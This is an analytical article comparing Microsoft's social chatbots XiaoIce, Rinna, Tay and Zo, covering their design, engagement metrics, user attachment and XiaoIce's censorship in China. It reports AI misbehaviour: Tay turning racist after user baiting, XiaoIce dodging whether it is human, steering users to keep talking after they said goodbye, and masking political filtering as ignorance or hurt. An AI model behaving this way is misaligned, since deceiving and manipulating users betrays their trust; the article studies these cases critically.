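# Why Microsoft's social chatbots fared so differently in China, Japan and the United States

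## What social chatbots are and how Microsoft came to run four of them

A social chatbot is a program built for open-ended conversation and companionship rather than for finishing a task. Between 2014 and 2019 Microsoft ran four well-known ones: XiaoIce in China, Rinna in Japan, and Tay and then Zo in the United States. XiaoIce and Rinna gathered millions of users. Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter the day it launched in March 2016, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Zo ran from December 2016 to 2019 and drew criticism for refusing to engage whenever a user mentioned certain subjects, including the Middle East and the Qur'an.

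Microsoft thus got very different results from related technology. According to Santa Clara University's ethics blog, some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" bot. The popular account extends this contrast to the users, with polite Asians talking to XiaoIce and Rinna and rude Americans talking to Tay. The same blog post also cited a different suggestion, made by the journalist Peter Bright in Ars Technica, that XiaoIce worked in a very different environment from Tay's.

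Different results are weak evidence of differences between users if the bots also differed, so it matters how closely the programs were related. In *Much more than a chatbot*, an article for Microsoft's own news site, Spencer (2018) reported that XiaoIce, Rinna and Zo ran on a single framework. Spencer did not include Tay, which had been offline for two years, and its link to XiaoIce looks looser. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said that XiaoIce's success had made the company curious whether a similar project would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". His statement describes XiaoIce as an inspiration for Tay but doesn't show how much code the two bots shared. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, list the United States as a launch region for their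 system only from August 2016, five months after Tay. Tay may therefore have had less in common with XiaoIce than Zo did.

### What makes a chatbot social

People have talked to chatbots since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built Eliza, a program that matched patterns in a typed sentence and rephrased it as a therapist's question. Later systems reserved airline tickets, and assistants such as Apple's Siri answered questions and set reminders. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, distinguish social chatbots from these systems by their purpose. A social chatbot is meant to be a virtual companion, so it does well when the user wants to keep talking, whereas a booking system or an assistant does well when it ends the conversation quickly. A social chatbot may also report the weather or recommend a song in the course of a chat.

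Designers give such a bot a persona, a fixed character with an age, a sex, tastes and a manner of speaking. All four Microsoft bots presented as young and female. Because the bots had no task whose completion could be counted, Microsoft measured their success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. Shum and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, expect a CPS of 1 from a web search, up to 3 from a personal assistant, 3 to 7 from a system that handles travel plans or customer complaints, and 10 or more from a social chatbot. They put XiaoIce at 23. *りんな* (Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016), Microsoft Japan's paper on Rinna, reported about 19 and treated a session as over once the user had been silent for 30 minutes.

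### Finding a reply and composing one

Retrieval means choosing a reply from a store of sentences that people or the bot have already written. Suppose a user types "I have an exam tomorrow and I can't sleep". The program searches its store for a similar message, much as a search engine looks for web pages. It finds "Big test in the morning, wide awake" and returns the reply that message received, "Close the book, you know more than you think." The reply sounds natural because a person probably wrote it. If the store holds nothing similar, the user gets a poor match. For example, advice about a maths test may appear in a conversation about a blood test.

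In neural generation, a trained neural network composes a new reply word by word. From a very large number of message-and-reply pairs, it learns to assign a probability to every possible next word, given the message and the words produced so far. For the same sleepless student, it might produce "Which", then "exam", then "is", and end with "Which exam is it? I'll keep you company", even if nobody has ever written that reply before. The network can respond on any subject, including those missing from the store, but its developers cannot read all its possible replies beforehand, as they could in principle with a store.

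XiaoIce relied on retrieval at first, and neural generation became part of its core system in August 2017. If neither method yields a usable reply, or if the user's message contains something improper, the bot gives an editorial response, which is a line staff wrote in advance, such as a suggestion to talk about something else.

### How users' words come back out of a bot

Microsoft presented these bots as learning from the people who talked to them. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported the company's promises that Tay would get smarter with more conversation and would record chats to tailor its language to particular people. Learning in this loose sense can mean several mechanisms with quite different risks, and neither promise specifies which of them Tay had.

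The crudest mechanism is repetition on command. A user writes "repeat after me" and adds a sentence, which the bot then posts. The program itself doesn't have to change, but the sentence now appears under the bot's name. Repeating an insult does little harm in a private chat, where the user who wrote it reads it back, but on a public account a stranger may see the bot's post without the user's request. Anyone who hears of the trick can use it in seconds. If it depends on a built-in function, the developer can stop it just as quickly by switching that function off.

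A bot can also store conversations and later reuse sentences from them in replies to other people. This is slower and spreads the words to more people. By 2018, Zhou and colleagues reported, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations, which amounted to more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs. Such a store mixes users' sentences with the bot's own earlier ones, so one user's abuse or home address can surface in another user's chat. A harmless sentence can also become harmful in a new context. For example, "Of course, why not?" is a fine reply to a lunch invitation but a terrible one to a question about suicide. XiaoIce's developers removed personal information and inappropriate content from the store. A filter of that kind can catch an address or a slur, but it can't catch "Of course, why not?" if it checks only the sentence itself. However, staff who discover a bad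 sentence can delete it, because each one is stored as a separate item.

In retraining, by contrast, the developer uses conversations as training data for the neural network, as XiaoIce's team did with the same store. This shifts the probabilities behind all the network's replies. The conversations have no effect until the next round of training, and a few hostile users among millions may change very little. But if enough bad material gets in, it is hard to find and harder to remove. Staff have no single sentence to delete, and the network may compose insults that no user typed. The surest repair is to clean the data and train the network again.

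Screenshots make up much of the public evidence about bots of this kind, but they are weak evidence of how a bot learned, because a racist reply looks the same whichever mechanism produced it.

### Who sees a reply, and who can stop it

In a one-to-one chat, only the user sees what the bot writes. In a group chat, the other members see it too. They often know one another, and one of them added the bot. On a public feed such as Twitter, or Weibo in China, strangers can read a reply, copy it and compete to provoke a worse one.

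Microsoft's Asian bots were partly public too, so the contrast with Tay is not simply one of private against public. XiaoIce spread first through groups, and users added it to 1.5 million of them within 72 hours of its launch, but it also had a public presence on Weibo. Rinna ran mainly on the messaging service LINE, where it had 2.1 million contacts, but Wu and colleagues record that it joined Twitter at the end of 2015, about three months before Tay, and soon had 30,000 followers there. Users also made some of their private chats public, and by August 2015 they had shared more than 6 million conversations with XiaoIce this way.

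Both the bot's developer and the service it runs on can stop a bad reply. The developer can build filters into the bot, for instance by cleaning the store or by adding a blocklist, a list of words or topics that make the bot refuse or change the subject. The service does its own platform moderation, using rules and filters, and can delete a post, suspend an abusive user or ban the bot.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two has kept a bot well behaved. Two days after Tay's launch, Fortune compared it with XiaoIce and wrote that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, and that local watchdogs would probably shut down people who baited it. The remark about watchdogs was a guess. If it was right, moderation protected XiaoIce both by cleaning the text it learned from and by reducing the number of people who baited it. An engineer who examined only the bot's own filters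 would have missed both effects.

### The four bots and their owners

| Bot | Launch | Country | Main platforms | Persona | End or present owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | 29 May 2014 | China | WeChat, QQ, Weibo | Teenage girl, first 16, later 18 | Independent XiaoIce company, after a spin-off announced in July 2020 |
| Rinna | 31 July 2015 | Japan | LINE; Twitter from the end of 2015 | Schoolgirl | rinna Co., Ltd., founded in 2020 |
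| Tay | 23 March 2016 | United States | Mainly Twitter | 19-year-old woman | Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours |
| Zo | December 2016 | United States | Kik at first; later Facebook Messenger, GroupMe, Twitter and others | Young woman | Microsoft closed it in stages, March to September 2019 |

Microsoft launched two more bots in 2017. Ruuh ran on Facebook Messenger in India, and an Indonesian version of Rinna ran on LINE. The Indonesian bot had 1.6 million users, according to Jakarta Jive's *Rinna*.

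Microsoft no longer runs any of the four. In July 2020, Microsoft (2020) said that it would license all XiaoIce technologies to the new company, keep an investment interest, and put Zhan Chen in charge of the Japanese subsidiary. A press release from the Japanese company エーアイ (2023) listed Chen as president of rinna Co., Ltd.

### What it means to have fared well

Social chatbots are usually judged by their popularity, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Zhou and colleagues credit XiaoIce with 660 million "active users" by July 2018, but explain that they mean subscribed users. Spencer's November 2018 article opens with 660 million users worldwide and closes with 100 million "friends". According to Fortune, XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo in 2016 and chatted with 15 million of them. XiaoIce was hugely popular by any of these counts, but comparisons between countries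 are less certain because one bot's total may consist of followers and another's of people who talked to it.

XiaoIce's 660 million users do not seem to have made its future secure. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the spin-off would cut XiaoIce's staff by two thirds and leave Microsoft with a small share. The bot's founder, Li Di, later lost control of the project. In *独家对话“小冰之父* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said he was forced out while investigating corruption. According to the article, the company had stopped its Chinese team from training large language models just as the boom in them began. The article mostly gives one side of the dispute. Rinna, with far fewer users, seems to have lasted. *AI Rinna*, an entry in the startup directory NeuronFeed, lists it as active with 8.6 million LINE contacts,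 though the entry is thin and reads like promotional copy.

Regulators can also end a popular service. According to 钛媒体's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？*, ByteDance and Alibaba announced in July 2026 that their chatbots Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest, would withdraw their custom characters, which many users had treated as companions. The withdrawal was to take effect on 15 July, the day new Chinese rules on human-like AI services came into force.

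Inoffensive output does not guarantee survival either. In 2026, Microsoft decided to retire Mico, a cartoon persona for its Copilot assistant, ten months after building it. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it*, Mico had embarrassed nobody, unlike Tay, but had made too little impression.

Benefit to users is the hardest to establish. Shum and colleagues cite users who said that talking to XiaoIce had given them a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging. Users volunteered these comments and the bot's maker reported them, with no comparison to people who did not use it. CPS does not measure benefit either, because an hour spent trying to make a bot swear can raise the average as much as an hour of comfort. Shum and colleagues nonetheless treat long sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value in daily life, and they list the longest in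 each country: 29 hours 33 minutes with XiaoIce, 17 hours 7 minutes with Rinna, and 23 hours 43 minutes with Zo. By that measure, the American bot did better than the Japanese one. But it is far from clear that 29 hours with a chatbot benefits anyone, and XiaoIce's developers seem to have had doubts too. Zhou and colleagues say they limited each session to 30 minutes "for the sake of the user's health".

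## XiaoIce in China: how it worked and why people kept talking to it

Li Di started the XiaoIce project at Microsoft at the end of 2013, while working on the company's search engine, Bing. Much of the industry was building voice assistants at the time. He told 凤凰网 in 2026 that the project's code name had been Social Agent. The first version relied a good deal on search. According to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014), it drew on 15 million pieces of real conversation that Chinese web users had written in the previous few years.

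Zhou and colleagues, who built XiaoIce, give the fullest account of the system. They describe its sixth generation, as it stood in 2018, so some of the parts covered below are newer than the version journalists compared with Tay in 2016.

### From a message to a reply

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the system with a conversation about music. A man tells XiaoIce that he is nervous because his company has asked him to sing in a competition. XiaoIce encourages him and brings up its idol, Ashin, the lead singer of the band Mayday. The man asks whether it really likes Ashin that much, and XiaoIce asks in return whether he doesn't like him. He answers, "I don't like him, neither dislike him."

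That sentence is nearly useless as a search query on its own, because "him" could be anyone. The program keeps a record of the names mentioned in the session, so it can replace "him" with "Ashin" before it searches. It also completes fragments. When the man later writes that he has never heard of "that", the program substitutes the title of the song under discussion, *The Time Machine*.

Next, the program estimates who is writing and in what mood. It uses classifiers, small models that each sort a message into one of a few categories. One identifies the topic, another picks one of 11 purposes such as greeting or asking, and others label the mood and the user's opinion of the topic. If the program recognises the account, it adds the information it has stored about the user. At this point in the conversation, it described the man as a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman whose mood had improved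 from sad and nervous to neutral. A set of rules then produces a similar description of the reply to look for. Here the reply should stay on the subject of Ashin, sound happy and positive, and suit an 18-year-old girl who likes music.

A central controller passes the message to the right part of the system. A photo goes to a component that comments on images, and a request for the weather goes to one of 230 special functions, which Microsoft called skills. An ordinary remark like the one about Ashin goes to Core Chat, the general conversation engine.

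Core Chat gathers candidate replies from several sources. It searches the store of message-and-reply pairs for messages like the user's and takes up to 400 of the replies. A neural network composes up to 20 more. Up to 400 others come from a separate store of single sentences, which the team collected from public lectures and quotations in the news. These sentences have no message attached, so the program finds them through related topics. If a user asks about Beijing, it also looks for sentences on the Badaling section of the Great Wall and on Beijing snacks, since a search for "Beijing" alone would tend to return paraphrases of the user's own remark.

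The neural network works from the two descriptions as well as the message. Call the description of the user u and the description of the wanted reply r, each a list of numbers. The network combines them into a single list v = σ(Au + Br), where A and B are tables of weights that it learned in training and σ squeezes every number to between 0 and 1. It uses v in composing every word, so the persona affects the whole sentence and not just its opening. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose the network gives "Why" a probability of 0.2, "not" after "Why" 0.6, and the end of the sentence after that 0.9. The reply "Why not?" then has a probability of about 0.11. Zhou and colleagues contrast this network with an ordinary one that gave its age as 16 and then, when the user rephrased the question, as 18. XiaoIce gave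 18 both times, and when the user asked whether it had also been 18 last year, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

A ranking program scores all the candidates, which can number more than 800. It checks how well each one fits the user's last message, the conversation so far and the description of the wanted reply. For replies from stored pairs, it also checks how closely the stored message resembles the user's. XiaoIce then picks at random from the replies that score above a fixed threshold, so a tester who tries a message once sees only one of several possible replies.

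The ranking program learned from example replies that people had scored 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant the reply was irrelevant or cold and likely to end the conversation, a 1 meant it would probably keep the conversation going, and a 2 meant it would delight the user and drive the conversation forward. When a user complained of a stomach ache, "Exercise is good for your health" scored 0, a question about whether the user had been drinking hot water scored 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. The scale did not separately measure whether a reply was good advice.

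The last resort is an editorial response, which XiaoIce also uses if a component fails or takes too long. These lines are meant to keep the conversation going, so instead of "I don't know", XiaoIce might send "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" A user who has just typed something obscene may not notice that the bot has declined to answer.

### A retrieval system until 2017

From 2014 to 2016, XiaoIce was a retrieval system, and people had written its most human-sounding lines. Neural generation did not arrive until 17 months after Tay. In July 2014 Liu Jun, a journalist at the newspaper Southern Weekly, interviewed XiaoIce over Weibo and asked about the happiest thing in its life. It answered "Being alive", according to an article that Microsoft later carried on its site. XiaoIce could not compose that sentence at the time, so someone on the web or on Microsoft's staff had written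 it.

Even in 2018, XiaoIce depended mainly on retrieval. Zhou and colleagues had three judges rate replies to several thousand test conversations on the same scale from 0 to 2. When the system used only stored pairs, 35% of its replies scored 0, a failing score. When it used only the neural network, 67% did, although the team had trained the network on 50 million human conversations. Adding the network to the stored pairs reduced the failures to 23%.

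The developers of a retrieval system can decide what kinds of sentences it stores, which matters when comparing XiaoIce with Tay.

### The persona as a filter

The store began with text from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and the comments under news stories. Before adding a message and its reply, the team's software labelled the pair much as it labels a live message. It kept the pair only if the reply was empathetic and fitted XiaoIce's persona. Personal information and inappropriate content were also removed.

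The team's way of choosing the persona made this condition stricter. Zhou and colleagues collected the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as having a "desired" persona or not, counting inappropriate requests, swearing and bullying against them. Most of the people who passed were young women, so for WeChat, China's largest messaging service, the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. They designed other personas for other platforms and regions. In China, a bullying reply should therefore have been rejected both as inappropriate content and as out of character.

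The analysis is a weak argument for a young female persona. Zhou and colleagues do not give the share of young women among all the people they sampled. If young women wrote most of the conversations, they would form the majority of almost any selection. The finding also concerns who swore least, not whom users most want to talk to. Global Voices described XiaoIce as a 16-year-old girl within a month of its launch, so the team must either have done the analysis before the launch, using conversations from elsewhere, or have found support afterwards for a choice it had already made.

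The team applied the same filter to XiaoIce's own conversations with users, the source of 70% of its replies by 2018. XiaoIce therefore learned from users too, but only from conversations that passed the filter. Zhou and colleagues do not explain whether it reused its own earlier answers or sentences that users had typed. If it mostly reused its own answers, users could influence it only indirectly, by changing which answers it gave. If it reused users' sentences, it depended much more on the filter. The share may have been a good deal lower in March 2016, when Tay appeared.

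It is hard to judge how well the filter worked because Zhou and colleagues do not report what proportion of pairs it rejected or how often something offensive got through. Their tests rated replies for relevance and warmth. Their paper is good evidence that XiaoIce had a serious filter, but only weakly supports the idea that the filter alone kept it out of trouble, especially as Chinese platforms and censors imposed their own controls.

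Chinese users were sometimes rude to XiaoIce, so the filter did have a use. *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Nautilus, 2016), published two months before Tay's launch, reports that Liu Jun asked XiaoIce why it didn't get mad when so many people mocked and insulted it. XiaoIce told him to ask its father. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a long chat in which a user calls XiaoIce stupid, shameless and a liar, and XiaoIce replies that it is "a kind liar". These cases don't show how common abuse was or whether any of it was coordinated, but they are evidence against the idea that XiaoIce stayed pleasant because nobody in China was rude to it.

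### How conversations grew longer

Zhou and colleagues set out to maximise conversation-turns per session (CPS), usually averaged over one to six months. They used a long period because a bot can easily stretch a single conversation by repeatedly saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Users soon tire of this and stop coming back, which lowers the long-run average. The team also tracked the number of active users, since a few devoted users could keep CPS high while everyone else left.

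In theory, XiaoIce's developers treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a program repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward. The actions are replies and skills, and the reward comes from the user's continued responses. In practice, the developers worked mostly by trial and error. They tested new components on users against the old versions and kept those that raised conversation turns per session (CPS) or the number of active users, rather than having XiaoIce train itself to hold people's attention. They acknowledge that they had yet to show the value of running the whole system on the mathematical model.

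| Generation | Launch | CPS | "Active" users | Some of the main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Retrieval from stored pairs |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More platforms |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice; launch in Japan |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Chat about music and films; launch in the United States |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generation; two-way voice calls |
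| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | New models of users' emotions |

CPS rose from 5 to 23 before XiaoIce's core system used any neural generation. The largest jump, from 7 to 19, came in the year when the team added images and voice. Images probably helped, because in a separate test the component that comments on pictures doubled CPS in conversations that contained pictures. But each new version combined many changes, and the users also changed as XiaoIce spread to new platforms and countries, so the table cannot show how much any one feature contributed.

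In narrower tests, adding neural generation and the store of single sentences raised CPS by 0.5 within two weeks. A component that changes the subject when the user seems bored raised it by another 0.5 over a month. That component looks for signs such as "OK" or "I see" and picks a new topic that is fresh, popular and close to the user's interests. These gains are small next to the overall rise. "The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" attributes the flat figure after 2016 partly to the new skills, such as controlling household devices, which are meant to finish a task quickly and so shorten conversations.

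Zhou and colleagues also compare XiaoIce's 23 with an average of 9 for conversations between people, which comes from their own user study. The difference is weak evidence that XiaoIce was better company. People have jobs, get tired and sometimes run out of things to say, whereas XiaoIce answered within seconds at any hour and had software for finding another subject.

The user numbers need more caution than CPS does. The "active" users in the table are subscribers, some of whom may have added XiaoIce once and never written to it again. Shum and colleagues gave XiaoIce's total as 100 million in January 2018, but Zhou and colleagues later gave 500 million for August 2017. The totals conflict even though Harry Shum and Li Di co-wrote both papers. In a test on Weibo, Zhou and colleagues seem to have counted more strictly. They found that active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million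 in three months after they introduced the new models of emotion, while CPS did not change significantly. The models may have attracted more users without lengthening their conversations, but Zhou and colleagues give no figure for Weibo users without the new models, so other causes could explain part of the growth.

### Attachment as an aim and as a risk

Emotional attachment was an aim of the product. Shum and colleagues list building "emotional attachment to users" as a key feature of XiaoIce, and Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with excerpts from one man's chats over about two months. He began by testing XiaoIce's functions, talked about a Japanese comic within two weeks, and was asking for advice about girls by the fourth week. After seven weeks he was talking to XiaoIce almost every day. In the last excerpt a woman has just turned him down, and Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce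 has become his preferred choice whenever he needs someone to talk to.

The authors present his case as a success. In a section on ethics, they also write that XiaoIce can never replace a human companion and should instead help users connect with other people. The excerpts don't show whether it did that for him. In the same section, the authors insist that users must never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet when this man asked in his first session whether XiaoIce was human, it told him that he would know after chatting with it more. When he asked whether it wasn't an AI chatbot, it answered, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". He evidently suspected the truth, so he may not have been misled. But XiaoIce didn't give him a plain answer either time, and its first reply gave him a reason to keep talking.

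The conversation about Ashin contains a similar tension. The man called the subject boring and said he was going to bed just before XiaoIce introduced the song. Zhou and colleagues cite the exchange to show their topic-changing component at work, and note that he had been about to end the conversation. He stayed, listened to the song and liked it. The exchange seems to have been pleasant and isn't evidence of harm, but it also shows that the software was built to keep a user talking after he had said he was leaving.

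Many people brought XiaoIce more serious troubles. One of its most popular skills, called Comforting Me For 33 Days, starts when the program detects extremely negative feelings, and by the time of the paper it had started in more than 50 million sessions. Spencer reported that XiaoIce received love letters and gifts, and that a group of fans invited it to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came. Chen (2021) interviewed Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing who had a virtual boyfriend made by XiaoIce. She had turned to him after a painful break-up and told him her troubles. Some of her friends had seen therapists, but she thought therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective.

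Nothing in Melissa's account suggests that XiaoIce harmed her, and the bot may have been the best help available at a price she was willing to pay. The risk is that people will use a bot in place of help it can't provide. In the chat where a user calls XiaoIce a liar, she also asks what the point of living is if even XiaoIce finds love out of reach. XiaoIce replies that it "just feels unreal and fantasy-like". The user may have meant the question lightly, since she keeps chatting and later jokes that she is falling in love. But the reply doesn't address her question, and it would have been no better if she had been serious. Zhou and colleagues print the chat as an example of how XiaoIce wins a user's trust.

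XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation lasted more than 29 hours and ran to 7,151 exchanges, or one every 15 seconds. The authors checked that the user was a person, not a bot, and give the record as evidence that XiaoIce forms long-term relationships. Their 30-minute limit on sessions only forced users to take small breaks, so a user who came straight back each time could fill 29 hours with about 60 sessions. The CPS figures would then show about 60 rather long chats instead of one alarmingly long one.

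In any case, averages don't show how common heavy use is. If nine people have sessions of 10 exchanges and a tenth has a session of 140, their CPS is 23, the same as XiaoIce's. Zhou and colleagues publish the average and the records but not how many people fell between the two and talked for hours every day. They had the logs to work this out, but without that figure nobody outside the company can tell.

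"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" warns that XiaoIce's personality is so "perfect" that no real person could match it, and that people who talk to it for a very long time might become addicted. The paper discusses whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from everyone except XiaoIce, and concludes that users should be in control unless the system detects a risk of harm to themselves or others. For example, the system can force a break after a very long chat, or suggest bed to someone who starts a long one at two in the morning. A lonely person who talked to XiaoIce for 20 minutes every afternoon, and to nobody else, would set off neither safeguard.

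Chinese regulators have since addressed this kind of dependence in new rules, which TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) calls the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The rules bar services from fostering unhealthy emotional dependence and from producing content that triggers extreme emotions in minors, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao reportedly joined Doubao and Qwen in withdrawing custom characters. Doubao's notice, however, directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance was moving its companions out of its main chatbot rather than abandoning them.

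### XiaoIce after Microsoft

By then XiaoIce had lost most of its importance. Microsoft spun it off in July 2020, saying it wanted to "accelerate the pace of local innovation" and the commercial use of the technology (quoted in Synced, 2020). That description was optimistic, since the spin-off came with the deep staff cuts Caixin reported. Li became chief executive, and Harry Shum, by then a former Microsoft executive, headed the company.

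The new firm raised money within months. In November 2020 it agreed with Microsoft's Chinese business to sell AI and cloud services to large companies, according to TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di*. It kept offering companions such as Melissa's boyfriend and also built virtual presenters and "digital employees" for business customers.

Large language models then overtook the technology behind XiaoIce. Li told 凤凰网 that Shum, who controlled the company, had kept the Chinese team from training such models, even though the company had 100 million yuan in cash. Li instead had the Japanese team train them with computing power borrowed from Microsoft, and says that by the end of 2023 it had made six of the top ten models in a Japanese ranking. The Chinese products did not benefit. Li was removed in 2024, and by 2026 the company had closed its main app, X Eva, and most of the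 founding team had left.

Li founded another company, Nextie, at the end of 2025 and began testing its first product on 17 September 2026. The product is a group of AI agents that can lose their tempers, refuse requests and vote one another out. Li still wants people and AI systems to live in one network, and he regards whatever he is working on as XiaoIce. But he no longer believes in companionship as a standalone product, and he told 凤凰网 that using emotional intelligence only for a virtual boyfriend is thinking too small.

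## XiaoIce under Chinese platforms and censorship

XiaoIce's first stay on WeChat lasted three days. Tencent, which owns WeChat and the older messaging service QQ, removed the bot from one or the other three times between 2014 and 2019, amid complaints ranging from spam to politics. XiaoIce therefore had much more trouble in China than its reputation as the "nicer" bot suggests. Many English-language reports of these events call it Xiaobing, the romanised form of its Chinese name.

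### Three days on WeChat

Microsoft launched XiaoIce on WeChat on 29 May 2014 through 100,000 accounts that appeared as individual users, all with the same name and profile picture. Tencent deleted almost all of them on 1 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. Microsoft complained that many of the accounts had vanished from chat groups within two hours and without notice.

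*Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot* (Gao, 2014) reported that Tencent accused Microsoft of creating large numbers of spam accounts and prompting users to add XiaoIce to group chats. Tencent also alleged that the bot automatically collected users' birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, according to Global Voices. Microsoft denied the accusations, called XiaoIce an entertainment tool, and said that the customer information it stored temporarily was safe. It described the bot's removal as the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl".

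The spam accusation is hard to dismiss, since 100,000 identical accounts look like spam whatever their purpose. The complaint about groups is also plausible, because XiaoIce joined 1.5 million groups in its first 72 hours, or about 15 per account. The privacy accusation is harder to judge, because a bot in a group chat may receive messages from members who never chose to talk to it, but neither Gao nor Global Voices cites evidence of what Microsoft collected.

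Tencent may also have had a commercial motive for removing XiaoIce. Bing had only 0.9% of the Chinese search market in April 2014, whereas WeChat had more than 600 million users. Eric Jing, the project's head developer, told China Daily that XiaoIce would eventually bring Microsoft's search results to phones that did not have Bing installed. At the launch Microsoft announced an exclusive partnership with WeChat, but Tencent said it had nothing to do with the bot. Tencent might have objected to another company building a search business inside its app regardless of what XiaoIce said, so the removal is poor evidence about the quality of the bot's replies.

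The developers themselves gave better evidence on that point. Gao reported that they admitted XiaoIce could be too talkative and cynical because it had learned all its language online, where explicit talk about sex was common. The South China Morning Post later reported that Tencent had also published screenshots of the bot using "lewd language".

The admission is evidence against the idea that XiaoIce behaved well because its source material was clean. Censors can delete criticism of the government from the web and still leave plenty of sexual talk and sarcasm, and the bot evidently picked up both. The strict filter that Zhou and colleagues described in 2018 was either absent at the launch or too weak to keep such material out. The admission doesn't show how much the source material contained of the kind of racist abuse that led Microsoft to shut down Tay.

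### Public replies on Weibo

About a month after the removal, Microsoft revived XiaoIce on Weibo, which Tencent did not own. The bot had more than 400,000 followers there within two days, according to Global Voices.

On Weibo, people could summon XiaoIce by tagging its account in a post or comment, and it replied with a public comment in the same thread. At first it also commented under popular posts, and some users complained of spam. Microsoft responded with three rules, which it published in XiaoIce's voice. The bot would talk only to friends and followers, it would join a conversation only if the post's author or the group's owner had tagged it, and it would not reply much faster or better than a person.

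The rules had little effect because people kept tagging XiaoIce. Zhou Hongyi, the chief executive of the technology company 360, complained that it was filling Weibo's comments with flirtation, nonsense and insults. His complaint attracted more than 64,000 comments, and XiaoIce wrote about a third of them. When one user in the thread mentioned going to take a shower, the bot, whose persona was then a 16-year-old girl, gave a reply that Global Voices translates as an offer to bathe together. When somebody asked it about Ma Huateng, the founder of Tencent, it answered "Grass Mud Horse", a meme whose Chinese name sounds like an obscene insult.

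Almost two years before Tay appeared, XiaoIce had flirted with strangers and sworn at Ma, a businessman, in front of a large audience. Neither remark was as serious as Tay's racism, and Microsoft's staff may have written the insult to Ma as a joke. But XiaoIce stayed on Weibo, so private conversations and clean language can't explain its success.

### The political filter

XiaoIce was much more cautious about politics. Soon after its return, a Global Voices writer asked it on Weibo to name China's leaders over the previous four terms, or the Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. It replied, "Don't talk to me about all that, I have no idea". Tests in November 2016 produced the same behaviour on many subjects, which suggests that the answer was not just a poor match from its stored replies.

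CNN's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reports that in one set of tests, XiaoIce answered a question about the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan spiritual leader, with "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" It also avoided questions about the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square, about President Xi Jinping and about Donald Trump, who had just won the American election. China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese censorship, had already reported similar evasions and highlighted screenshots from Su Yutong, a Chinese dissident in Germany.

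*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reports more of XiaoIce's replies. The bot gave evasive or irrelevant answers to "Steamed Bun Xi", a mocking nickname for the president. It answered a question containing the words "topple the Communist Party" with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." XiaoIce did not yet compose its own sentences, so a person must have written that reply. It reads like something Microsoft's staff wrote for such questions, and if so, they had expected people to test the bot on politics and publish the results.

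Microsoft could have produced these responses with a blocklist of political subjects, which would have needed constant updating. CNN explains that Chinese internet users write "64" or "8964" for the crackdown of 4 June 1989, and that censors add new codes and nicknames to their lists as they discover them. If XiaoIce had such a list, its reaction to "Steamed Bun Xi" suggests that someone was keeping it up to date. Its evasion about Trump suggests that the filter covered political subjects beyond the Chinese ones that censors forbid.

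Microsoft declined to comment to CNN. Days later it told Fortune that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" to give everyone the best experience. It did not name the topics or admit that the filtering was political, although the tests leave little doubt that it was.

XiaoIce may also have blocked users who kept raising taboo subjects. TechStory (2016) reported that it blacklisted them, and the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that they might be "berated or blacklisted". Both relied partly on other outlets' coverage, so this claim is less certain than the evasions, which CNN's reporters saw for themselves. Blocking would have been a much stronger measure than changing the subject, because it would have taken a companion away from users and removed those most determined to make the bot say something it shouldn't.

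Patrick Poon, a researcher at Amnesty International, told CNN that political filtering of this kind would be a worrying trend. He accused foreign technology companies of legitimising the Chinese government's suppression of free speech. A bot that discussed Tiananmen freely would probably not have lasted long in China, where the government had already blocked Facebook, Twitter and Google, but Microsoft still chose how to present the filter. A notice that XiaoIce could not discuss a subject would have told users that a restriction existed. XiaoIce instead claimed ignorance or acted hurt. Microsoft said that a quarter of XiaoIce's users had told it they loved it, so a hurt reply could make asking a political question feel like being unkind to a friend.

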